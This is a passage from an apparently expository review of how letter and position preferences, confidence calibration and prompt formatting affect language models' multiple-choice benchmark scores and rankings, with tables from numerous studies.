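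Letter patterns can arise without any lasting preference. Ali also had single models answer the same questions in up to 100 passes. When every answer used fresh randomness, none of 12 such runs showed a pattern. When all questions in a pass shared one random seed, Qwen2.5-7B favoured the same letters throughout that pass, and accuracy on questions with the same correct letter rose and fell together across passes. When they shared the same few-shot examples instead, Llama-3-8B copied the letters in those examples.

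### What the two methods cannot tell apart

Fei and colleagues' method can't identify a preference that all models share. Raising every model's preference for A by 0.3 and lowering A's intercept in every question by 0.3 leaves the position and content part of the utility unchanged. Apart from a side effect on the estimated difficulties, the fit to the data is equally good. The estimated preferences are therefore best read as differences between models. If nearly all models avoid D, the method will attribute this to unattractive options at D.

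Rotated questions solve this problem because the same option appears at every letter. The eigenvalue test doesn't take full advantage of this because it detects only patterns in which models differ. Comparing average accuracy at each letter in the rotated answers, as in the answer-moving test, would show a shared preference directly. Ali's table also doesn't record which distractor each model chose, so it cannot show whether two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option.

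Like the answer-moving test, neither method separates label bias from position bias or detects a preference for long or confident wording. Both studies had models answer directly. Ali's largest model had 22 billion parameters, and Ku found that stronger models with long reasoning switched between right and wrong answers on only 0.5 to 6.2% of questions after shuffling.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that subtracting an estimated answer preference from a score is risky. They analysed right-or-wrong records of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and estimated how much each model's performance varied with the correct answer. Some preferences are obvious. On one true-or-false task, a model got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the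 answer "No" wrong, and another model did the reverse.

Two models had almost equal totals, 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers. Removing the estimated effects dropped one from 396th to 814th and raised the other from 344th to 97th. But these effects can reflect real skill as well as a preference for an answer. For example, a model may do well on questions whose answer is "No" because it is good at finding contradictions.

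Luo and colleagues also tried a similar correction on a smaller set of models for which they had scores based on the option texts, without letters. The correction lowered the correlation between the letter-score ranking and the text-score ranking from 0.98 to 0.88. Text scores have their own biases and don't give the true ranking, but the correction clearly did not reproduce the effect of removing the letters.

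A formula like Fei and colleagues' should be more reliable when fitted to rotated answers. Ali tried a simple version in which each option has its own appeal, ability raises the appeal of the correct one, and each model has a fixed letter preference that affects every question. This version explained much, but not all, of the letter pattern. The weakest models with strong letter preferences answered correctly in exactly one of the four rotations more often than it predicted, and 21 of the 24 models answered correctly in all four more often than predicted. A letter preference that dominates on hard questions but has little effect on easy ones would produce both results. Fei and colleagues' fallback term works this way, but neither they nor Ali fitted it to rotated answers.

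## How do confidence and accuracy vary across models and subjects?

A letter preference can decide an answer only when the model is unsure of it, so it helps to know how sure the model is. Researchers measure this in three main ways:

- Letter probability is the probability that the model gives to the letter it picks, such as 70% for B on the barometer question.
- Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes next to its answer when the prompt asks for one.
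- Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that give the model's most common answer. If a model answers B in 40 of 50 samples, its self-consistency is 0.8.

Letter probability loses most of its value as a measure of confidence when a model reasons before answering. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that has just written that the answer should be C will give C a very high probability, however poor the reasoning was. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a related effect in models that accept images. Reasoning usually made the probability of the chosen answer a worse match for accuracy, but it made self-consistency a better match in all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

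Stated confidence tends to be high whatever the question. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), the stated confidence of models of that time was mostly between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, and their accuracy was much lower. Self-consistency has a different problem on multiple-choice tests. With four options, it cannot fall below 25%, and a model that always picks D has a self-consistency of 100% even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

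### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

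ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 40% | 50% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 60% | 10 | 3.0 |
| High | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 | 7.5 |

The ECE is 12.5 percentage points. It doesn't show the direction of the error, so researchers often also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Here overconfidence is 76.5 − 68 = 8.5 points, which is smaller than the ECE because the model's underconfidence in the low bin offsets part of its overconfidence in the other two.

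A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. If the model above stated 68% on every question, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always states 68% has an AUROC of 0.5, while a model that is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1.

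### Before and after post-training

In 2022, language models seemed to be well calibrated before post-training. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, took a correct and an incorrect option from each of many multiple-choice questions and asked a 52-billion-parameter model whether each was true. When the model gave options a certain probability of being true, roughly that share of them were true.

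Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards replies that people prefer, were poorly calibrated. A temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order. For example, a 99% to 1% split between two options becomes 86% to 14%. The training had apparently inflated the models' confidence but left much of the information in the probabilities intact.

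*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes evidence that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training, and that post-training makes their calibration worse even when it improves accuracy. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the same kind of change. *DiCal* (2026) also reports it for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, where the original model was well calibrated and its post-trained versions were clearly overconfident.

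The training objective is a likely reason. Initial training penalizes a model according to the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If one continuation is right 70% of the time, the model minimizes its penalty by giving it a probability of 70%, and giving it 60% or 90% would increase the penalty. In training on preferences between replies, matching the true frequency does not minimize the penalty in this way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained to imitate example replies were better calibrated than the third, which was further trained on preferences.

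The chat format may add to models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. On MMLU questions without answer options, the difference reached 19.6%.

Post-trained models differ a lot in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

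### Agreement without accuracy

Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* is a large test of self-consistency. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The 265,000 samples form 5,300 entries but cover only 394 different questions, because several participants often ran the same one.

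Ding took the most common answer in each entry as the model's answer. These are some of the GPQA results, in per cent except for the ECE, which is in percentage points:

| Model | Average self-consistency | Accuracy | Entries with self-consistency of 0.8 or more | Share of those that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82 | 52 | 62 | 36 | 30 |
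| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 48 | 77 | 48 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no chain of thought | 80 | 52 | 59 | 39 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 79 | 58 | 59 | 28 | 22 |

The second and third rows cover the same questions, as do the last two. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer across samples more often than mini did, but it was not more accurate. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, it was right 52% of the time, hardly more than its overall 48%. We can infer from these figures that it was right about 35% of the time when fewer samples agreed, so agreement predicted accuracy to some extent. Agreement was a better predictor for mini with chain of thought, which was right 72% of the time at high agreement and about 38% otherwise.

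Self-consistency predicted correct answers better on AIME than on GPQA. Its rank correlation with correctness ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. One likely reason is that GPQA questions have fewer possible answers. A model that cannot solve an AIME problem may produce many different numbers, but on GPQA it has only four letters to choose from and can easily repeat one of them for a bad reason.

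Many of the confident errors were systematic. On 28% of the GPQA questions that participants gave to GPT-4.1, every participant who ran the question got a confidently wrong result, despite using different prompts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a possible mechanism in a few GPQA Diamond questions. Weak models answered these questions almost at random, while stronger models converged on one plausible wrong answer, so a stronger model can be more consistent without being more accurate.

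Nobody recorded which model versions the participants used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with known versions from April 2025, sampling 20 answers per question. GPT-4.1 again had higher self-consistency than mini (0.89 vs. 0.82), and each was right 48% of the time. The difference in ECE (41 vs. 34 points) was too small to be reliable with so few questions.

### Shuffled options

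High agreement could also come from a preference for certain letters. To test this, Ding ran mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter, with the options in their original order and in two random orders. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. A model can therefore give the same letter in nearly all of 50 samples and still choose a different option after a shuffle.

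Both models also chose D too rarely, about 16% of the time for mini and 15% for GPT-4.1, before and after shuffling. This suggests a bias against the letter or the last position. But with 48 questions, a model without this bias would have about a 95% chance of choosing D between 13% and 37% of the time, so the 15% is weak evidence without the second and third answer orders. Those orders add less evidence than new questions would because they reuse the same ones.

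The bias against D does not explain why mini's accuracy fell. The correct answers were already spread evenly over the four letters, so a fixed letter preference should lower accuracy about as much before shuffling as after. The fall could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals for the two accuracies overlap (35% to 65% and 19% to 41%), or the original order could have helped the model in some other way.

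### The Claude check

Ding also tested three Claude models on the same 48 questions, with only 10 samples each and without controlling temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest self-consistency, averaging 0.94, and reached 0.8 or more on 88% of the questions. It was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ding sees the GPT-4.1 pattern again, in which the top model is more consistent than the middle one but no more accurate. However, Opus's accuracy of 58% and Sonnet's of 63% differ by only about two questions.

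GPT-4.1 and the Claude models often made the same confident errors. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases for Haiku (67%), 10 of 14 for Sonnet (71%) and 6 of 12 for Opus (50%). To estimate how often they would match by chance, Ding shuffled each model's wrong answers between questions, which preserves any preference for particular letters. The resulting rates were about 31%, 38% and 27%, respectively. The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet, but not for Opus.

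Wrong answer keys could be part of the explanation. All four models missed the same six of their 46 shared questions, including one where all four answered D and the key was B. Opus 4.7's 58% is also surprisingly low for a test on which the best model now scores 96%, so these 48 questions may be unusually hard, or the set-up may have lowered the models' scores. The main results come from an early-2025 model family that was not trained in long reasoning, so they may not hold for newer reasoning models.

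### Stated confidence in newer models

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) studied stated confidence on larger samples in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They asked ten models for a letter, a short justification and a percentage confidence on up to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, and 87.3% of its answers were right. Several other models were strongly overconfident. On questions with images, all eight models tested were overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.1 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and as much as 59.6 points for another model.

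The same contrast between developers appears in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), where models had to find answers themselves instead of choosing from options. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the basic version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

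But a developer's name is a poor guide to calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private four-option questions, three times each. Their main measure is the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.81, and a right one only 0.01. Guessing at random and stating 25% gives an average of 0.1875, and lower scores are better. These are the results for some of the models and for one human volunteer:

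| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 | 82.7% | 8.6 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 34.4 |

The best and worst Gemini models belong to the same generation, but they differ far more than the three developers' best models do. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were about equally accurate, but Flash-Lite's expected calibration error (ECE) was twice as high.

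Refusals make the GPT-5 models look slightly better than they should. The models sometimes declined to quote copyrighted books, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. The average penalty for such a guess is 0.1875, much smaller than the penalty for a confident error. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the questions, while the Claude models refused almost none.

### Overconfidence follows difficulty

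Calibration also varies between kinds of question. ConfidenceBench has 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions and slightly underconfident on the last kind. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four.

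A model can be overconfident in one subject and underconfident in another just because one is harder. If it states 80% confidence on every question, it will be overconfident by 30 points in a subject where it gets half the questions right and underconfident by 10 points in one where it gets 90% right. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern among 11 models. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, but most of the overconfidence came from difficult sets, such as logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. On easy science and reading questions, every model except Llama 3.1 8B tended to be underconfident.

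One experiment varied difficulty without changing the subject. Models predicted the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated the probability that the prediction was within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task became easier, but by much less than the true probability did. Models marketed for reasoning were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the others.

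### Physics, chemistry and biology

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared three models from 2024 on science questions at several levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the ECE of stated confidence in points, for high-school questions from MMLU and expert questions from GPQA:

| Model and level | Physics accuracy | Physics ECE | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry ECE | Biology accuracy | Biology ECE |
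|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, high school | 60.0 | 28.4 | 67.0 | 20.7 | 90.0 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, high school | 48.7 | 40.9 | 59.5 | 30.9 | 89.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, high school | 72.0 | 20.6 | 79.0 | 12.5 | 94.8 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, expert | 35.0 | 47.0 | 30.6 | 50.7 | 54.3 | 29.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, expert | 28.9 | 55.6 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 47.1 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o, expert | 43.3 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 48.5 | 68.6 | 20.1 |

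All three models were almost perfectly calibrated in high-school biology and badly overconfident in high-school physics. The difference came mainly from accuracy, since their stated confidence barely changed. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, confidence in physics and chemistry stayed between about 81% and 93%, while accuracy ranged from 29% to 79%. The models were well calibrated in biology because their accuracy there happened to be close to their usual confidence.

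The three families therefore shared a pattern and differed mainly in level. Calibration error also depended on how confidence was measured. For Llama 3 70B, the average ECE over nine combinations of subject and level was 27 points for stated confidence, about 17 for letter probability, and 34 for a method that combined stated confidence with agreement among three samples.

Reasoning models have a different accuracy pattern, and a subject that was hard for earlier models can be easy for them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that they did more than 25% better in physics than in the other subjects of GPQA Diamond, probably because many physics problems can be solved in a series of simple mathematical steps.

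A model's confidence can differ between subjects even when its accuracy is similar, though the difference is small in the known example. In *SciPredict* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro predicted the results of scientific experiments and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Without background information, it was right on about 26% of the questions in both chemistry and physics, but its average confidence was 4.37 in chemistry and 4.56 in physics.

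### Thirty-three models in six subject groups

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) uses AUROC to measure how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Cacioli gave 33 models up to 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six subject groups, and asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The average AUROC was highest for applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, at 0.75, and lowest for natural science and formal reasoning, at 0.66 for both.

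The table shows three of the groups for seven models. The accuracies, in per cent, follow from the error counts.

| Model | Applied: accuracy | Applied: AUROC | Formal: accuracy | Formal: AUROC | Science: accuracy | Science: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.4 | 0.85 | 95.2 | 0.78 | 95.6 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.8 | 0.80 | 96.4 | 0.68 | 95.2 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 0.84 | 94.8 | 0.75 | 92.0 | 0.69 |
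| GPT-5.4 | 88.4 | 0.82 | 83.6 | 0.54 | 88.8 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 66.0 | 0.63 | 47.2 | 0.55 | 62.0 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77.2 | 0.77 | 93.6 | 0.76 | 92.0 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 235B | 78.0 | 0.64 | 83.2 | 0.57 | 87.2 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.4's confidence was informative in applied subjects (95% interval 0.74 to 0.89) but close to useless in formal reasoning (0.45 to 0.63). An application that trusted GPT-5.4's answers above a certain level of confidence would work much better for law than for mathematics.

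OpenAI's models differ in which subjects they answer most accurately. GPT-5.4 nano did far worse in formal reasoning than in applied subjects, while gpt-oss-20b did far better in formal reasoning. This is probably because gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, whereas GPT-5.4 nano may have chosen a letter without reasoning first. Whether a model reasons first may therefore affect which subjects it does best in more than who developed it.

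Average AUROC differed by family, at 0.78 for the Claude models, 0.69 for the Gemini models and 0.57 for Google's open Gemma models. The evidence that families have distinct patterns across subjects is weaker. Subject profiles had an average correlation of 0.41 between models from the same family and 0.09 between models from different families, but only the Claude models clearly resembled one another when Cacioli tested each family separately. A model's profile also correlated at only about 0.16 between random halves of the questions.

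A newer model can have a higher AUROC without being better at lowering its confidence when it is wrong. Cacioli looked at questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 4 31B corrected 82.6% of Gemma 3 27B's confident errors, but was almost as confident as Gemma 3 27B on the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but its confidence on the rest was 81%, down from 89% for Opus 4.1.

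Parsing errors can distort these results too. Cacioli's script found no confidence score in 980 of gpt-oss-120b's 1,500 replies and filled in 50 for each. In the first version of the study, Cacioli interpreted the resulting AUROC of 0.53 as a peculiarity of the model. Without the filled-in scores, the AUROC was 0.80.

### Small categories

The more accurate a model is, the fewer errors there are to study. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC was 0.89 in applied subjects and 0.49 in science, where it made only seven errors. Cacioli's narrow 95% interval for science, 0.47 to 0.50, probably understates the uncertainty. An AUROC that close to 0.5 could arise if all seven errors carried the highest confidence, in which case resampling them could never produce an error with lower confidence.

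GPQA Diamond is even less suitable for comparing subjects, with 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology. For a model that gets 80% of the biology questions right, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 19) = 0.092, or 9.2 percentage points

One question changes the biology score by 5.3 points. If the model scores about 80% in both biology and physics, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so a gap of less than 20 points could easily be due to chance. Calibration is even harder to measure, because the model makes only about four errors in biology.

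### Are letter preferences stronger where knowledge is weak?

They should have more effect there, because the spread in the answer-moving test grows with the share of questions a model guesses on. The earlier example model, which picks A 55% of the time when it guesses, would have a spread of about 5 points in a subject where it scores 90% and about 21 points in one where it scores 60%.

To show that the preference itself becomes stronger, an evaluator would have to divide each subject's spread by the share of questions guessed, or compare only low-confidence answers. The evidence so far is indirect. When Zheng and colleagues removed the estimated letter preference, the answers that changed were mostly low-confidence ones, but a constant preference would produce the same pattern. The fallback in Fei and colleagues' formula allows a different preference on hard questions, but it makes the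 predictions only slightly more accurate. Ding's models avoided D on difficult questions, but the study had no set of easy questions for comparison.

Low confidence is also an imperfect sign of guessing. GPT-4.1 chose D too rarely on questions where its self-consistency was mostly high, so some of its apparent certainty may have come from a preference for certain letters. A better test would rotate the options of several hundred questions per subject and compare how often the same model picks each letter when it is wrong.

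## How much do these biases change scores and rankings?

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40. Its expected score depends on which letters it guesses and how often each letter is correct on those 40 questions:

expected score = 60 + 40 × Σ (share of guesses on a letter × share of correct answers at that letter)

If each letter is correct equally often, the sum is 25% whatever the letter preference, which gives 70 points, as in the earlier example. Suppose instead that A is correct on 40% of the questions, B and C on 25% each, and D on 10%. A model that guesses A 90% of the time and splits its other guesses among the remaining letters scores about 75. A model that favours D in the same way scores about 65. The scores differ by about ten points even though both models can answer the same questions without guessing.

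Few large tests are that uneven. In Ovcharov's Ukrainian law questions, A was the correct answer 29% of the time. If the other letters were correct equally often, the model that favours A would score 71.4, only 1.4 points more than with a balanced answer key.

### What a balanced key does not fix

The calculation assumes that a model either picks the correct option reliably or guesses at random. But a letter preference can also make a model miss questions that it would otherwise get right. Suppose a model strongly favours the correct option on 60 questions, slightly favours it on 20 and does no better than chance on the last 20. Without a letter preference, it scores 60 + 20 + 5 = 85. If it prefers A strongly enough to outweigh the slight preferences but not the strong ones, it answers A on the other 40 questions, gets 10 of them right and scores 70. With a balanced key, it loses 15 points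 whichever letter it prefers.

A letter preference can also help a model's score by accident. If the model had leaned towards a distractor on each of those 20 questions, answering A instead would have raised its number of correct answers from zero to five. Two models with equally strong letter preferences can therefore lose different amounts, or one can lose while the other gains.

An answer key that is balanced over a whole test may be unbalanced within a subject. Suppose a subject has 20 questions and a model answers A on the eight it doesn't know. The number it gets right by luck has a standard deviation of √(8 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 1.2 questions, which is 6 percentage points on the subject score. A model that guesses at random has the same standard deviation on a single run, but averaging over repeated runs reduces it. Averaging doesn't help with the model that answers A, because it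 gets the same score every time.

Luo and colleagues report that two versions of Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 questions right on a 250-question task about humorous changes to names. One version was about 30 percentage points better than the other when the correct answer was A, and about 35 points worse when it was C. An answer key with a different mix of letters could have put either version clearly ahead.

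### Answers that change while the score stays the same

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) tracked individual answers to 60 reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Each model received every question in three versions: the original, one with the letters shifted by one place, and one with the last option moved to the front along with its letter. Each model also received the original a second time, to show how much its answers vary when the question stays the same.

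GPT-4o answered 39 of the 50 questions with an objectively correct answer correctly (78%), both before and after the letters changed. But 11 of its answers were different. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong option to another. Repeating the original questions changed only four answers. GPT-4o was right in all three presentations on 31 questions (62%).

Newer OpenAI models fell into two very different groups:

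| Models | What changed | Answers compared | Different answers | Different on exact repeat | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten versions of GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | Letters | 498 | 95 | 26 | 26 | 31 |
| Ten versions of GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | Order | 500 | 113 | 26 | 33 | 48 |
| Thirteen versions of o3, GPT-5, 5.5 and 5.6 | Letters | 644 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thirteen versions of o3, GPT-5, 5.5 and 5.6 | Order | 645 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

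In the first group, moving an option changed 23% of the answers but raised the average score by only 3 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Among the 81 answers that switched between right and wrong, gains outnumbered losses by 15. If each switch was equally likely to go either way, that difference would have a standard deviation of 9.

Satla and Nagaraj requested a temperature of 0 for the first group and did not specify one for the second, and they warn against treating the difference between the groups as an effect of temperature. Thinking before answering is a more likely cause, but they did not vary it.

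Option order still affects some frontier models' scores on medical questions. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, compares scores with the answer options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. Small models tended to be affected more than frontier models. On a small set called M-ARC, Grok 4's score varied more when the options were shuffled than when they stayed in the same order across repeated runs.

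Changing the instructions made little difference to strong thinking models. Ku tested eight models with a plain prompt, one that assigned the role of an expert instructor, and one that asked for only the answer letter. On 1,037 law school admission questions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each scored within 2 points of their own results across the three prompts. On a separate test of 77 questions, changing the prompt raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score from 53% to 70%. But that model scored between 62% and 63% with all three prompts on the larger set, so the 17-point gain was probably due to chance.

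Small models are more sensitive to how the questions are worded. *Position* (2025) compares the scores of seven open models, with one to seven billion parameters, on original questions and on 20 rewordings of each. A model's original score differed from its average score on the rewordings by up to 15 points, enough to change how some models ranked.

### When do rankings change?

A bias changes the order of two models only if its effects on their scores differ by more than the gap between those scores. Lowering every score by ten points leaves the ranking unchanged, but a bias that barely changes the average score can reverse the order of two models that are half a point apart.

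*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) measured these effects on 11 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Shuffling the options in three MMLU subjects changed the ranks of five models. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, and the chat version of Llama 2 13B rose from ninth to fifth. The two best models kept their places.

Alzahrani and colleagues measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. They report 0.564 for the shuffled options, which means 12 of the 55 pairs switched order. (The paper describes a rescaled version of tau, but its numbers match the ordinary one.) Shuffling would probably have a smaller effect on a whole leaderboard. The three subjects have only about 300 questions, and the models scored between 29% and 50% on them before shuffling, so they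 must have guessed often.

Alzahrani and colleagues also ran the answer-moving test on all of MMLU. With every correct answer at A, Llama 2 7B rose from last place (41.8%) to first (66.4%), just ahead of Yi-34B. Fifteen of the 55 pairs of models switched order, but only four did when every correct answer was at D. Ordinary tests don't put every correct answer at A, but this extreme case shows how far a strong letter preference could distort a ranking. Smaller changes to the prompt, such as removing the subject name, left tau above 0.9.

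Rankings are much more stable when the models differ widely in ability. Luo and colleagues gave 18 open models 2,399 questions, then reassigned the letters while leaving the options in place. The models chose the same option again in only 57% of cases and the same letter in 19%. Yet ranking 17 of these models by the probabilities of the option texts instead of by their letter choices moved the average model by only 0.6 places. These models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so most of the gaps in ability between them were probably too large for the change of method to reverse.

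On a crowded leaderboard, even a small adjustment can move a model past dozens of others. Among 1,348 models, excluding the estimated effect of the correct answer's letter or word moved the median model by 61 places. When Luo and colleagues re-estimated every model's ability with these effects included, only 28 of the original top 50 stayed in the top 50. This does not prove the original ranking wrong, since the correction may also remove real skill.

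Changes to the prompt's format can also reorder models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made changes that should not affect the correct answer, such as adding typos or putting quotation marks and blank lines around the prompt. The table shows how many percentage points some of the models lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

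| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra marks around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These losses come from the worst of several changes, so a typical change lowers scores less. Typos lowered the models' scores by similar amounts, so the ranking changed little. Extra marks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score far more than the others' and changed the ranking most.

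Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the ranking of their six open models in 63% of cases, including those where two adjacent models swapped places. For the mildest changes, the rank correlation with the original order was about 0.9, which corresponds to one or two such swaps. For quotation marks and blank lines, it was between 0.63 and 0.67 without few-shot examples, roughly equivalent to one model moving three places. They did not reorder the options in these experiments, so the 63% does not measure the effect of letter or position preferences.

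A few questions can decide the order at the top of a ranking. On Ku's 77-question test, Kimi K2 Thinking came first with a perfect score with a plain prompt. When the prompt asked for only the letter, DeepSeek-R1 had the perfect score and Kimi missed three questions. Neither model's scores differed significantly between prompts.

### How the evaluator reads the answer

Some apparent biases come from how an evaluator reads a model's reply. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared each chat model's most probable first letter on MMLU with the answer it went on to write.

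| Model | Readings that disagree | Score by first token | Score by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2 | 50.8 |

Gemma moved from last place to second. It usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", so the first-token probabilities of the answer letters poorly predicted the letter it eventually wrote. Using the probabilities at a later token helped only slightly.

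The written answers also depended less on the order of the options. The researchers measured the entropy of each model's choices across shuffles, which is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 2 if it picks four options equally often. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 when the first token was scored and 0.68 when the written answer was scored. For Mistral, which usually started with the letter as instructed, it was 0.52 with both methods. The scoring method therefore probably caused part of the order sensitivity that earlier studies found in chat models.

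Reading the written answer causes problems of its own. Molfese and colleagues also compared the average scores of their eight small models under pattern matching and under extraction by a language model, using a corrected selection of MMLU questions:

| Questions | Extraction | Prescribed answer format | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Patterns | 57.7 | 57.6 |
| All | Language model | 58.0 | 60.3 |
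| Science and mathematics | Patterns | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| Science and mathematics | Language model | 43.6 | 47.2 |
| Humanities | Patterns | 54.8 | 52.7 |
| Humanities | Language model | 55.0 | 55.0 |

When answers were extracted by pattern matching, chain of thought did not improve the overall score and lowered the humanities score by two points. With the extraction model, it raised the overall score by more than two points and did not lower the humanities score. Pattern matching found no answer in 8.2% of the chain-of-thought replies, compared with 0.6% when the prompt prescribed a format, and each missing answer counted as wrong.

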